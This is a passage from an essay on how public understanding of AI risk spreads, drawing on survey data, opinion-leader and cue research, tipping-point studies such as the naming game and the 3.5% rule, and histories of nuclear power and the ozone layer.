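People seem to have picked up much of this knowledge by using AI. In the same survey, 53% had seen AI give them a wrong answer that sounded real, 47% had heard people say that AI can hallucinate, and 40% said they knew what this meant. Loss of control is harder to learn about this way, because using a chatbot gives people little experience of it.

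About 42% agreed with a survey statement closer to the subject, that generative AI systems, which produce text or images, "can only do what humans tell them to do", and 33% disagreed. Some who agreed may only have meant that a chatbot waits for a request. The survey took place nine months before the break-ins of July 2026, which may have changed how some people would answer.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two more recent surveys of largely the same people. In June and July, 43% of 1,320 adults had heard, read or seen "a great deal" or "a lot" about AI, and 24% had come across little or nothing. These figures had barely changed since February and March, but opposition to new data centers in people's own area had risen from 49% to 61%. People apparently changed their minds without hearing much more about AI in general, perhaps because what they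 heard was different.

Even people's reports of how much they have heard are imprecise. Answers in the first survey and in the second, four months later, had a correlation of only 0.56. A person's exposure can change in that time, but much of the mismatch probably comes from guessing. A third of adults in the first survey were also not sure whether the federal government or the states should lead in regulating AI.

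None of these questions measures how many people can discuss a technical risk competently, and neither survey covered how often people discuss AI. Without both figures, it is hard to say how far a competent minority's knowledge spreads.

### Opinion leaders and their contacts

A population may not need many people who can discuss a technical risk competently if the rest can turn to them. In *Personal Influence* (1955), the sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld studied how about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, made decisions about shopping, fashion, films and public affairs. They argued that ideas often spread in two steps, first from the media to "opinion leaders" who follow a subject closely, and then from these leaders to their friends and families. They found opinion leaders at every level of society, and people often consulted one woman about films and another about politics.

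A simple calculation shows how many people a competent minority could reach. Suppose that a share p of the population can discuss AI risk competently and that everyone has k contacts, drawn at random from the population. Each contact has a 1 − p chance of not being competent, so the chance that none of them is competent is (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of having at least one competent contact is therefore

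1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The next table gives the result for 20 contacts. The last column covers the case where only one in five competent people ever talks about AI risk, which has the same effect as dividing p by five.

| Share who are competent | Chance of having a competent contact | Chance of having one who talks about AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 4% |
| 5% | 64% | 18% |
| 10% | 88% | 33% |
| 20% | 99% | 56% |

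Increasing the share of competent people from zero to 5% raises the chance from zero to 64%, and increasing it to 10% adds another 24 points. The chance does not jump suddenly at any particular share, unlike in experiments on critical mass, where a minority that reaches a certain size can quickly win over a whole group. The table also shows that persuading competent people to speak up could matter as much as training new ones.

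This calculation is too optimistic because contacts are not random. People who understand AI often work together, study together or marry each other. Suppose that a tenth of the population belongs to a technical community in which 41% are competent, and that only 1% of everyone else is competent. The overall share is still 5%. If people know only members of their own group, almost everyone in the technical community has a competent contact, but only 18% of the others do. Across the whole population, 26% of people then have a competent contact, instead of 64%.

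If each person outside the technical community swaps one of their 20 contacts for someone inside it, their chance of having a competent contact rises from 18% to 51%. A nurse whose brother works on AI may therefore have better access to an explanation than the average person. People in technical communities would do much more for public understanding by talking to relatives and neighbors than by talking to each other.

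People also need to be able to tell which of their contacts are competent. Suppose six of someone's 20 contacts have confident opinions about AI, but only one of the six can discuss it competently. A listener who picks one of the six at random has a one-in-six chance of choosing the competent person. Katz and Lazarsfeld's opinion leaders were people whom others consulted, but popularity or confidence can lead people to consult someone who is wrong. Even a good explanation loses some of its content when the listener passes it on.

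### Learning from conversations about climate change

Research on climate change offers some evidence that people learn about a technical risk by discussing it. In a 2019 *PNAS* article, Matthew Goldberg and colleagues analyzed two surveys of the same Americans. People who talked about global warming more often with friends and family were more likely to learn that climate scientists agree on its human cause. Those who saw more scientific agreement then became more likely to accept that global warming is happening and that people cause it, and to worry about it. Knowing that scientists agree also led to more conversation, so the two could reinforce each other.

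Surveying the same people twice helps show which change came first, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment. Someone becoming interested in the environment might both talk and read more about it, and the reading could be what changed her mind. People can also choose to talk mainly with those who already agree with them.

The most important thing people learned about climate change was that nearly all climate scientists agree humans are causing it. People could pass this on without explaining how carbon dioxide traps heat, and a message that short can be repeated accurately many times. No equally short and accurate message exists for loss of control of AI, because AI researchers disagree widely about how likely it is. "Many experts are worried" is true, but a skeptic can answer that many others are not.

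### The Cambridge review board

Cambridge, Massachusetts, provided one of the best tests of how quickly people without scientific training can learn enough to judge a technical risk. In 1976, Harvard planned a new laboratory for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Some scientists feared that a dangerous microbe could escape. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings, and the city council asked for a pause in the riskier experiments while a board of residents studied the risks.

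The board had eight members, including a nurse, a structural engineer and the owner of a heating oil business. None of them did research on recombinant DNA. They spent roughly 100 hours over about four months questioning scientists on both sides and discussing what they heard. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended allowing the research, with stricter safeguards than the federal guidelines required. The council turned their recommendations into law the following month.

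The members had to weigh arguments for and against and make specific recommendations, which is close to the definition of competent discussion. Their success suggests that people without scientific training can reach that level within a few months. But nobody tested the members' knowledge before and after, and a unanimous verdict could reflect the influence of a few confident members as well as good understanding. The city had also chosen people who were willing to give up their evenings, and leading scientists came to answer their questions.

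If 5% of American adults each studied AI for 100 hours, that would take more than a billion hours in total. Most of them would probably need less, because explaining one risk to a friend takes much less knowledge than writing safety rules for a laboratory. But even ten hours each would be a lot to ask of people who rarely think about AI risk.

Most residents of Cambridge did not have to study genetics, because they could decide whether to trust eight neighbors who had examined the evidence and agreed.

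### Voting without knowing the details

In political science, a "cue" is a simple piece of information, such as an endorsement, that people rely on instead of the details. In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, Lupia (1994) studied cues in California's 1988 vote on five complicated insurance reform proposals, on which campaigns spent more than $80 million. Lupia surveyed voters and compared those who knew a lot about the proposals with those who knew little.

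Poorly informed voters who knew the insurance industry's position on a proposal voted much like well-informed voters, while those who did not know it voted quite differently. An angry driver could thus vote against whatever the insurers supported without reading the proposals. People could score points on Lupia's knowledge test by leaving wrong options blank, so some of the voters he counted as well-informed may have been lucky guessers. Under stricter scoring, poorly informed voters who knew the industry's position look less like well-informed voters, but they still resemble them more than voters who knew neither the details nor the position.

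These results call into question whether the public needs many people who can discuss a technical risk competently. In Lupia (2004), *Models from The Democratic Dilemma*, a voter is competent if she makes the choice she would have made with more information. Someone could meet this standard without being able to explain anything about the proposal. Similarly, many people supported protecting the ozone layer while misunderstanding what had damaged it.

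*The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, a later study by Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins, makes the benefit of cues less certain. They interviewed 1,002 voters leaving polling places in San Diego in 2008 about Proposition 7, which would have required California's utilities to get at least half of their energy from renewable sources by 2025. Like Lupia, they found that voters who knew a cue, that the electricity companies opposed the measure, voted like those who knew basic facts about it.

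But the researchers also checked whether people's votes matched what they said they wanted from energy policy. Most votes did, and neither facts nor cues made a match more likely. Voting as an informed person would may therefore matter less than it seems. Supporters of renewable energy who voted no were far more common than opponents who voted yes, which suggests that some people reject a complicated proposal to be safe. An unfamiliar AI law on the ballot could similarly lose votes, even among people who want regulation.

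The check was imperfect. Burnett and colleagues acknowledge that a supporter of renewable energy could have voted no because she thought Proposition 7 was badly designed, and her vote would wrongly look like a mistake. The sample was also unusually well educated (72% of those over 25 had college degrees), so people who knew few facts about the measure may have had other knowledge to draw on.

### When cues fail

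Lupia and Mathew McCubbins built a model to work out when people should trust advice. A speaker tells a voter which of two choices is better for her, and he may lie. In the basic model, he can persuade her only if she thinks he probably shares her interests and might know which choice is better. If she knows little herself, those beliefs about him also have to be correct for her to choose well.

In a simplified example, a speaker always knows the answer, and he tells the truth if he shares the voter's interests and lies if he doesn't. If 90% of the speakers she hears share her interests, following their advice makes her right 90% of the time. If only 30% do but she still believes 90% do, she will be right 30% of the time and would do better by tossing a coin. Campaigns have a reason to create this mistake. In 1988, the insurance industry gave money to groups that appeared to speak for consumers.

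Voters have several reasons to misjudge a speaker on AI. Heads of AI companies know a lot about the technology but also profit from it. When they ask for regulation, they may be worried about the danger or may want rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Independent researchers have less to gain but may know less about the newest systems. When company heads asked for restraint in September 2026 and the president refused, people who trusted both got conflicting advice, while those who trusted neither were left without any they could use.

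In the model, advice can also deserve trust even when the speaker's motives are unclear. Penalties for lying or a good chance that somebody will check his claims can keep the speaker honest. So can having to give something up to send the message, because people are less likely to do that when the message gains them little. A company that delays a profitable product because of safety concerns is therefore more believable than one that only publishes a warning.

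When voters face a yes-or-no decision, cues from trustworthy groups that have examined it probably matter more than the voters' own competence. Most people will never read an AI bill, and they may not need to. Competence matters more before any trustworthy group has taken a position, or when a friend asks why they should believe a warning, since naming an endorser won't satisfy a friend who distrusts that endorser.

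Cues also depend on some people being competent. A journalist has to notice that an industry pays for a supposedly independent group, and members of a campaign have to notice when its leaders endorse a weak law. These people may be a tiny share of the population, and their position may matter more than their number. In Cambridge, eight of about 100,000 residents did the studying.

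## What share of a population can tip the rest

The eight residents in Cambridge had influence because the city had asked for their advice. A minority that nobody has appointed needs another way to win people over. Campaigners often hope this will happen by itself once the minority reaches a critical mass, the share beyond which its view or practice spreads to everyone else. The figures people quote most often are 10%, from a computer simulation, 25%, from an online game about naming a face, and 3.5%, from the history of uprisings against governments. These figures measure very different things, and none measures the share of people who can discuss a technical risk competently.

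### One person can stop a riot

Some people will do a risky thing alone, while others wait until many have done it. In Granovetter (1978), *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, each person has a threshold, which is the share of the group that must act before that person will. The main example is a riot, which gets safer to join as the crowd grows because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter.

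In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people in a square, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

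If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the same person as before breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends with one rioter. A reporter would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as peaceful citizens with one troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the share of people who have joined by time t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then

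r(t+1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. The result depends on the whole spread of thresholds, and the average can be very misleading. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When their standard deviation, a measure of spread, was just below 12.2, about six people ended up rioting. Just above 12.2, nearly all 100 did.

Chance also affects whether a riot spreads. Suppose each crowd is a random sample of 100 people from a large city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%. About 37% of crowds will have nobody with a threshold of 0, and another 14% will have exactly one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1. Just over half of all crowds will have at most one rioter, even though the city could produce a riot that everyone joins.

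Outcomes in real crowds may be less sensitive than this to small changes in the group. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in how individuals behave reduces that sensitivity, probably because someone occasionally acts before their threshold is reached and so triggers others who would otherwise not have acted.

A threshold model is a reasonable way to think about speaking up on AI risk. An engineer might sign an open letter only after 50 colleagues have signed, and a senator might call for a slowdown only after a few others have. If so, members of a silent profession may be concerned but lack a second or third person willing to speak. Under this model, the critical mass could also differ between groups.

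### The 10% simulation

The 10% figure comes from Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*. They used a version of the naming game, a simulation in which people settle on a shared word or opinion by talking in pairs. Everyone starts with opinion B except a committed minority, who hold opinion A and never change. The others can hold A, B or both. Each conversation has four steps:

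1. The computer picks a random speaker and then a random listener.
2. The speaker voices an opinion. Speakers who hold both choose one at random.
3. If the listener already holds that opinion, alone or together with the other one, both people keep only that opinion.
4. If the listener doesn't hold it, she adds it to the one she has.

A woman who holds B and hears A will hold both. She drops B if the next speaker also voices A, and drops A if the next speaker voices B. She can also drop one opinion by voicing the other to someone who shares it. At first, hardly anyone outside the committed minority voices A, so if the minority is a share p of the population, the chance of hearing A from two speakers in a row is about p². That is 0.25% when p is 5% and 1% when p is 10%, so doubling the minority makes this kind of conversion four times as likely. Converts then voice A, which speeds up the next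 conversions.

In a very large population where anyone can talk to anyone, the critical share for the committed minority is 9.79%. Just below it, the population gets stuck with about 65% holding only B, 16% holding both and 10% converted to A, in addition to the committed minority. Just above it, the population no longer stays in this mixed state, and everyone ends up with A.

A smaller population eventually reaches agreement on A even when the minority is below the critical share, because a long enough run of lucky conversations will convert everyone. What changes at the critical share is how long this takes. If T is the time to agreement and N is the number of people, then

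- below the critical share, T grows like e^(αN);
- above it, T grows like ln N.

The number α gets smaller as the minority approaches the critical share. If α is 0.01, doubling the population from 1,000 to 2,000 multiplies the waiting time by about 22,000. Above the critical share, the same doubling lengthens it by only about 10%. In a population the size of a country, a minority that is clearly too small would in practice never tip the rest.

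Xie and colleagues recommend the model for cases in which people lose little by changing their opinion. It therefore suits slang better than politics, where people who change their minds can lose friends or votes. Xie and colleagues also mention that the American civil rights movement began shortly after African Americans passed 10% of the population. This is weak support, because the 10% in the simulation are people who promote one opinion and never waver, whereas a population group includes many people who neither promote an opinion nor hold one so firmly.

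The critical share also varies between similar models. According to *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), a review of this research, it ranges from 10% to 40% in the naming game when some people are more committed than others. *Role of Committed Minorities in Times of Crisis* (2012) used a different model, in which people copy their neighbors on a grid. A committed 1% had negligible influence while the population firmly agreed, but could convert everyone during a crisis, when opinion was already shifting. If anything similar happens with AI, the minority's size may matter less than whether it is ready when an event unsettles people.

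### The 25% experiment

Centola, Becker and colleagues tested critical mass on real people in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). They recruited 194 participants online and assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. Each group saw a picture of a face. In every round, the computer paired people at random, and both partners typed a name for the face. They each won 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Participants saw only their partner's choice and their own winnings, and did not know how large the group was.

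Each group soon settled on one name. Confederates, players secretly working with the researchers, then started using a different name and never gave it up. They made up less than 25% of the players in five groups and between 25% and 31% in the other five.

The larger minorities all succeeded, with at least 72% of the ordinary participants in each group switching to the new name by the end. In the groups with smaller minorities, an average of 6% were using it in the last round. In one pair of groups, a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

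The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group, and no group had a minority between 21% and 25%. With so few groups, the experiment alone shows only that the critical share in this game was probably in the low twenties. Centola and colleagues used a model to get a more exact figure of about 24%. The model assumes that people use the name they have seen most often in their last 12 encounters, and it correctly predicted 80% of participants' choices.

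The critical share in the model depends heavily on how much people remember. Suppose 25% of the group uses the new name and everyone else still uses the old one. The middle column of the table, calculated from those assumptions, gives the chance that the new name was used in most of the encounters one person remembers. The last column comes from Centola and colleagues.

| Encounters remembered | Chance that most were with the new name | Critical share in the model |
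|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | just over 10% |
| 12 | 1.4% | 24% |
| 100 | almost zero | 40% |

People with short memories switch easily because a few unusual encounters can mislead them about what the group is doing. People with long memories have seen the old name so often that only a large minority can get them to switch. An opinion about AI that rests on years of using chatbots may be closer to the long-memory case.

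The critical share also depends on which name people prefer. If a match on the new name paid twice as much as one on the old name, people would switch once the new name made up more than a third of their recent encounters, and the critical share in the model would fall below 10%. If people preferred the old name, the minority could still win but would have to be somewhat larger. Centola and colleagues wrote that they did not expect 25% to be universal.

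Centola goes further in an interview for Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution*, where he applies the result to Black Lives Matter and #MeToo and warns that activists who have reached 24% may give up because they see little effect. The experiment doesn't show this, though it could be true. Participants had no reason to care what the face was called and lost money whenever they failed to match. People who disagree about policing or sexual harassment care about the answer, and many lose nothing by disagreeing with a stranger.

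### The 3.5% rule

The smallest of the three figures comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who built a database of 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 with Maria Stephan. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), they included only campaigns that had at least 1,000 participants and aimed to overthrow a regime, and counted one as successful only if it reached its goal within a year of its peak. More than half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the violent ones.

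In a 2013 talk, Chenoweth presented what became known as the 3.5% rule: no government had withstood a challenge in which 3.5% of the population mobilized against it during a peak event. The percentage counts people at one event, usually a mass demonstration. Commons Library, a collection of resources for campaigners, explains that it is not the total who took part over the whole campaign, and that public support was usually much broader than the turnout. In the United States, 3.5% is nearly 12 million people.

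Chenoweth (2020), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, called the figure a rule of thumb that describes past movements. A movement that began in Bahrain in 2011 failed even though more than 6% of the population took part at its peak, and Harvard Magazine lists Brunei as another exception. The figure isn't a minimum either, because most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%. A page from Harvard Kennedy School, where Chenoweth works, mistakenly describes the rule as the observation that most successful movements tend to have mobilized at least that share.

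Large crowds may also be partly a result of success. People who would never join a hopeless protest may come out once soldiers hesitate or ministers resign, which would fit Granovetter's model. The crowd may then peak because the government is already falling. Chenoweth thinks that organization, momentum and leadership probably matter as much as size, and often come before it. The campaigns in the original data also took place before anyone was aiming for 3.5%. An organizer who uses social media to get that many people to one march, without years of preparation, may have a much weaker movement than earlier campaigns of the same size.

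The success rate of civil resistance campaigns reached 65% in the 1990s but has been below 34% since 2010, according to Harvard Magazine. Chenoweth attributes the decline partly to better control of information by governments and fewer defections by security forces. *Only a Moment in Time* (Dahl, 2026) also found that the effect of mass mobilization on democratization has varied over time. A threshold from one period may therefore not hold in the next, even for the same kind of campaign.

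### When opponents are committed too

The simulation and the naming experiment had no committed defenders of the old opinion, but the debate over AI risk has many. Some people profit from faster AI development, others sincerely think it will save lives, and groups such as Leading the Future have money to spend arguing their side.

The next table shows how much the results of Xie and colleagues' equations change when we add opponents who never give up opinion B. The results are for a very large population in which everyone else starts with B.

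| Committed to the old opinion | Committed share the new opinion needs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 13% |

The opponents raise the critical share only slightly, but they prevent full agreement even after it is passed. If 10% of the population are committed to B and 13% to A, about 78% end up holding only A. If the committed groups each make up 20%, about 43% end up holding only A, about 43% only B, and the rest both, whichever opinion most people started with.

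A campaign for slower AI development could therefore exceed the critical share found in an experiment that had no opponents and still end in a stalemate. The calculation assumes that both sides are equally persuasive and that everyone talks to everyone. In practice, people talk mostly to others on their own side, which would probably make the stalemate last longer.

In *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015), a smaller committed minority was enough to convert the others when those others held many different opinions. Americans who object to AI over jobs, electricity bills or surveillance don't share a single view that a campaign would have to defeat. But several committed groups, including campaigners on loss of control, are competing to give them one.

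### Real support and perceived support

People usually decide whether to speak by guessing what others think, and the guess can be far off. Pluralistic ignorance is a shared misjudgment of what others in the group think or do. For example, 60% of a company's employees might worry about AI while everyone believes that only 35% do. A worried employee who would speak up if half her colleagues shared her worry then says nothing, even though more than half do.

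When someone worried about AI stays silent, the worry looks rarer to everyone else. The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called this process the spiral of silence. People who think they are in the minority keep quiet to avoid isolation, so others hear the view less often, and more of its supporters conclude that they are alone. Even a view that most people hold can almost disappear from conversation this way.

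There is good evidence that people make this misjudgment about climate change. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) reports a survey of a representative sample of 6,119 Americans. Between 80% and 90% of them underestimated how many others were concerned about climate change and supported major policies to address it. Their estimates of support for the policies were too low by nearly half.

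*Misperceptions of climate attitudes among farmers and the general public* surveyed 467 farmers and 1,200 other people in Ireland and found that all groups underestimated how worried the public was about climate change. It also found a false consensus effect, in which people assume that others resemble them, as more worried respondents thought that other people were more worried too. The two errors can occur together. For example, if 70% of people are worried, a very worried person may guess 50% and an unworried person may guess 30%.

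Syropoulos (2025), in *Actual and Perceived Concern for Future Generations*, found that Americans also underestimate how much others care about future generations. This finding is closer to the argument about extinction, since most of the people who would lose from extinction haven't been born. Syropoulos suggests that correcting this misperception might get more people to act together on long-term problems.

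A pollster could easily check for the same mistake about AI by asking people to guess what share of Americans think AI does more harm than good. In Gallup's 2026 survey, the share was 39%. If most people guessed far below that, publishing the real number might get some of them to speak up. If they guessed correctly or too high, silence about AI would need another explanation, such as a lack of interest. Either result is possible, because years of news about data center protests may have made opposition to AI more visible than worry about the climate.

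The people close to us also affect how common a view seems. In one of Granovetter's examples, a man will join a riot when half the crowd has joined, and 48 of 100 people have. He would stay out if all of them were strangers. But he knows 20 of them, 15 of whom are rioting, and each friend influences him twice as much as a stranger. To him, the rioting share is

(15 × 2 + 33) / (20 × 2 + 80) = 52.5%

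so he joins. A few friends who speak openly about AI risk could similarly have more effect on someone than a poll of the whole country.

### Do the thresholds apply to AI risk?

The following table compares what the researchers counted and what happened when there was enough of it.

| Figure | Who was counted | What happened above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (Xie and colleagues) | Simulated people who never change their opinion | Everyone else adopted the opinion quickly |
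| 25% (Centola and colleagues) | Confederates who kept using a new name | Most of the group adopted the name |
| 3.5% (Chenoweth) | People at the largest event of a campaign against a government | The government nearly always gave in |

The research on tipping points is about people who never stop promoting a view, so the share of the public who hold a belief tells us little about whether the rest will adopt it. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters already thought extinction from AI likely. Nothing in the polling suggests that the others are rapidly coming round, although it is often claimed that they will once a quarter of the public accepts that AI could be catastrophic. This doesn't refute the experiment, because most of the 27% did not rank AI among their top issues and probably weren't promoting their view at every opportunity.

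The experiment also rewarded participants for agreeing on a name for the face, whichever name they chose, so a participant who noticed her partners switching had an excellent reason to switch too. Beliefs about AI, however, can be true or false. Hearing a belief from many people is some evidence for it, especially if they reached it independently, but a careful listener will also want to know why they hold it. She has much less reason to adopt it if they all got it from the same podcast.

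Being committed to a claim is different from being able to discuss it competently, and the two can conflict. The committed minority in the simulation can't be influenced by anyone. Someone who can discuss AI risk competently has to understand a reason against her own claim, and she should change her mind if that reason is strong enough. A population could therefore contain 10% who are committed and almost nobody who is competent, or the reverse. In the first case, the committed 10% might spread a slogan very effectively without correcting any misconceptions.

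The 3.5% rule concerns yet another activity, marching, which takes courage and time but not an understanding of how companies train AI systems. The rule also comes from campaigns to remove governments or win territorial independence, while a campaign for AI testing asks an existing government to pass a law. Chenoweth and Stephan's database excluded the American civil rights movement because it sought reform. Chenoweth has warned that the results may not apply to movements with other goals.

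A real threshold is most plausible for what people feel able to say. Mentioning an unusual danger at work is like using a new name for the face in a naming experiment, because how much a person loses by doing it depends on how many others are doing it. People in a profession or a parliament could therefore stop dismissing the risk as fringe quite suddenly, and the share needed to tip the rest could differ from one group to another.

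There is no similar reason to expect a tipping point in problems that depend on understanding. If a message loses part of its content each time someone repeats it, more speakers will spread the damaged version faster unless some of them can correct it. The chance of knowing a competent person also rises smoothly as the number of competent people grows. A sudden jump is still possible, for instance if people start correcting each other once misconceptions become embarrassing, but that would need separate evidence.

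### How to measure the missing number

To find out whether competent discussion has a critical mass, researchers would have to vary the share of competent people and measure the effect on everyone else. Polls can't isolate that effect, because places with many competent people also differ in education, work and politics.

One possible experiment would use 60 student residences of about 100 people each. Researchers would randomly assign ten residences to each of six shares: 0%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. In each residence, they would train the assigned share of students, chosen at random, until those students passed a test of competent discussion about loss of control. Scorers would grade the answers without knowing which residence a student came from.

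Six months later, the researchers would give the same test to the untrained students. They would also ask how often these students had talked about AI, whether they would feel embarrassed to raise the risk, and how many others they thought were worried. They could also pass a new article along a chain of students, as Jagiello and Hills did, to see whether messages now survived retelling better. If competence has a critical mass, the untrained students' scores should stay low up to some share of trained students and then jump, rather than rise gradually or hardly at all.

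Two more sets of residences would make the results easier to interpret. In one, the researchers would train students to promote a short warning about AI without teaching them the arguments behind it, which would separate the effect of commitment from that of competence. In the other, they would train students for the same length of time in something unrelated, such as first aid, to show whether any change came only from students spending time together in a course.

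The study would have to be large, because people who live together give similar answers. If about 70 untrained students in each residence took the final test, and 2% of the variation in their results came from differences between residences, the 700 students at each share would provide about as much information as 294 unconnected people. If around 20% passed, the study could reliably detect a jump of about nine percentage points between one share and the next, but could easily miss a smaller one.

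Even if the experiment showed a clear jump at 10%, the result would apply only to students who see each other every day. Adults in a town talk to each other less, remember their earlier views for longer, and face opponents who are also campaigning. Repeating the experiment in workplaces and small towns, with organized opposition in some of them, would show how much the threshold changes.

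## Nuclear power, the ozone layer, GM crops and nanotechnology

Nobody has run an experiment like this, so the best evidence on whether public understanding changes policy comes from earlier technologies. If a public must reach a certain level of attention or understanding before it can influence policy, the publics that did influence it should have reached similar levels first. Four histories allow a rough check: nuclear power, damage to the ozone layer, genetically modified (GM) crops, and nanotechnology, the use of materials smaller than about a ten-thousandth of a millimeter.

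### Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

For about two decades after President Eisenhower promised "Atoms for Peace" in 1953, American news mostly presented nuclear power as progress. Gamson and Modigliani's *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989) traced competing interpretations of nuclear power from 1945 onwards in television news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and opinion columns. The idea of progress was so dominant that a partial meltdown at a reactor near Detroit in 1966 got little coverage and caused no national controversy.

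On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania also partly melted. By then journalists had other frames to choose from. In the "runaway technology" frame, people have built something they can no longer control. In the "public accountability" frame, companies put profit before safety and nobody makes them answer for it. According to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, these two frames dominated the news after the accident, and *Time* put the reactor on its cover with the headline "Nuclear Nightmare". Reporters then looked for construction flaws and bad management at other plants, and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster strengthened both frames.

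The two accidents differed in how visible the danger was, as well as in how they were framed. In 1979, the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and small children near the plant to leave, which made the danger more visible than it had been in the earlier accident. Gamson and Modigliani also treated media discourse and public opinion as parallel systems, so their study doesn't show that one caused the other. But the contrast between the accidents suggests that people interpret an accident using ideas they already have, which would also apply to an accident involving AI.

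The public knew little about how reactors worked, and a substantial minority of Americans wrongly believed that one could explode like an atomic bomb. Clear majorities still wanted more reactors in polls from the mid-1970s, but by the early 1980s opponents outnumbered supporters.

American utilities ordered no new reactors for decades after 1978, and they later canceled all those they had ordered after 1973. Construction costs were rising, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than the utilities had expected. Public opposition is a weaker explanation, because orders had collapsed before Three Mile Island, while most Americans still supported nuclear power.

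Public opposition had a clear effect in some places. On Long Island, a utility finished the Shoreham nuclear plant but never ran it commercially, because the county and state governments refused to take part in an evacuation plan. The opponents didn't need national support, only the support of local officials whose cooperation the plant required.

National governments also reacted differently. The physicist Alvin Weinberg thought nuclear power did best where a strong central government ran it and people trusted officials, as in France. In the Netherlands, which has a less deferential tradition, opposition was strong enough to stop it from expanding. Germany, Belgium and Switzerland later decided to phase out nuclear power, while Britain, Finland and China planned new plants. People in all these countries had heard of Chernobyl, so awareness alone can't explain the difference.

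### Does more coverage create more opposition?

In the early 1980s, the sociologist Allan Mazur proposed that opposition to a technology rises with the amount of news about it, even when the news is balanced. Readers who can't judge the technical arguments may notice only that experts disagree, and decide it is safer to oppose the technology. If Mazur was right, anyone who gets a technology's risks into the news helps its opponents, however the articles present those risks.

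Mazur's evidence was that coverage and public reaction tended to rise and fall together. Opposition to nuclear power rose when Three Mile Island was heavily covered and eased when coverage declined. Gutteling, in *Mazur's hypothesis on technology controversy and media*, points out that Mazur measured public reaction only indirectly, for example by the size of demonstrations in a given year. An accident can also increase both coverage and opposition, so the two would move together even if the news had no effect on anyone's opinion.

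Mazur also studied fluoridation, the addition of fluoride to drinking water to protect teeth. Between 1945 and 1980, national opposition in the United States stayed low and stable even as media coverage decreased. This only weakly supports the hypothesis, because opposition should have fallen with coverage unless it was already about as low as it could go.

Local votes on fluoridation fit the hypothesis better. Most North Americans support fluoridation in surveys, but many local votes go against it. *Balanced Journalism Amplifies Minority Positions* examined newspaper coverage and letters to the editor before one such vote in Waterloo, Ontario. Opponents were better organized and more motivated than supporters. The resulting coverage was more often neutral than supportive or critical, but it discussed the risks of fluoridation more than its benefits. Readers could therefore see both sides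 treated fairly and still think mainly about the risks. The study analyzed the coverage, so it can't show how many votes this changed.

Mazur's argument also implies that technical information can alarm people even when experts find it reassuring, because mentioning a possible problem makes it seem more likely. Sandman and colleagues describe an experiment that found no direct effect of technical detail on readers' alarm. Detail also didn't make alarming stories more alarming or reassuring stories more reassuring. These results count against the idea that explanation itself frightens people, but they leave open whether months of coverage do.

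Zaller's idea that people average the considerations they remember could explain when Mazur's hypothesis holds. Suppose a woman has heard three good things about nuclear power and nothing bad. A balanced article that adds one reason on each side lowers the favorable share of her considerations from 100% to 80%. If she had heard three bad things and nothing good, the same article would raise that share from 0% to 20%. Balanced coverage should therefore hurt a popular technology and help an unpopular one, unless people give bad news more weight.

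Nuclear power and fluoridation both had majority support at first, but AI does not. In Gallup polling, Americans who say AI does more harm than good outnumber those who say the opposite by about four to one. More balanced coverage of AI might therefore leave opposition unchanged or even reduce it.

### The ozone layer as a failing shield

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy it. In May 1985, British scientists reported that the layer thinned severely over Antarctica each spring. The thinned area soon became known as the ozone hole.

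Ungar (2000), in *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture*, asked why the ozone hole led to some public understanding and concern while climate change did not. Ungar assumed that most people know little science, and argued that scientific progress is partly responsible. As specialists learn more, each person knows a smaller share of the total, and people have few reasons to learn about fields outside their own.

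People could understand the ozone hole through "bridging metaphors", familiar images that connect a scientific idea to everyday culture. They already knew from science fiction what happens to a spaceship when its shield fails and deadly rays get through. The ozone hole also caused what Ungar calls a "hot crisis", in which a danger seems immediate and concrete and affects daily life. A parent could picture her child getting skin cancer and could stop buying a particular spray can. Climate change had no equally simple image and seemed less immediate.

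According to Ungar, the image not only substituted for knowledge but also encouraged people to learn more. But what they learned was often wrong. Skeptical Science's *75% of Americans want to see climate change taught in schools* describes a later US study in which 73% thought that the ozone hole contributes at least a little to climate change. Mètode's *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?* reports that eight in ten people in Spain think the hole is the main physical cause. The mistake is understandable, because the CFCs that damage the ozone layer also trap heat, but the hole itself is not warming the planet.

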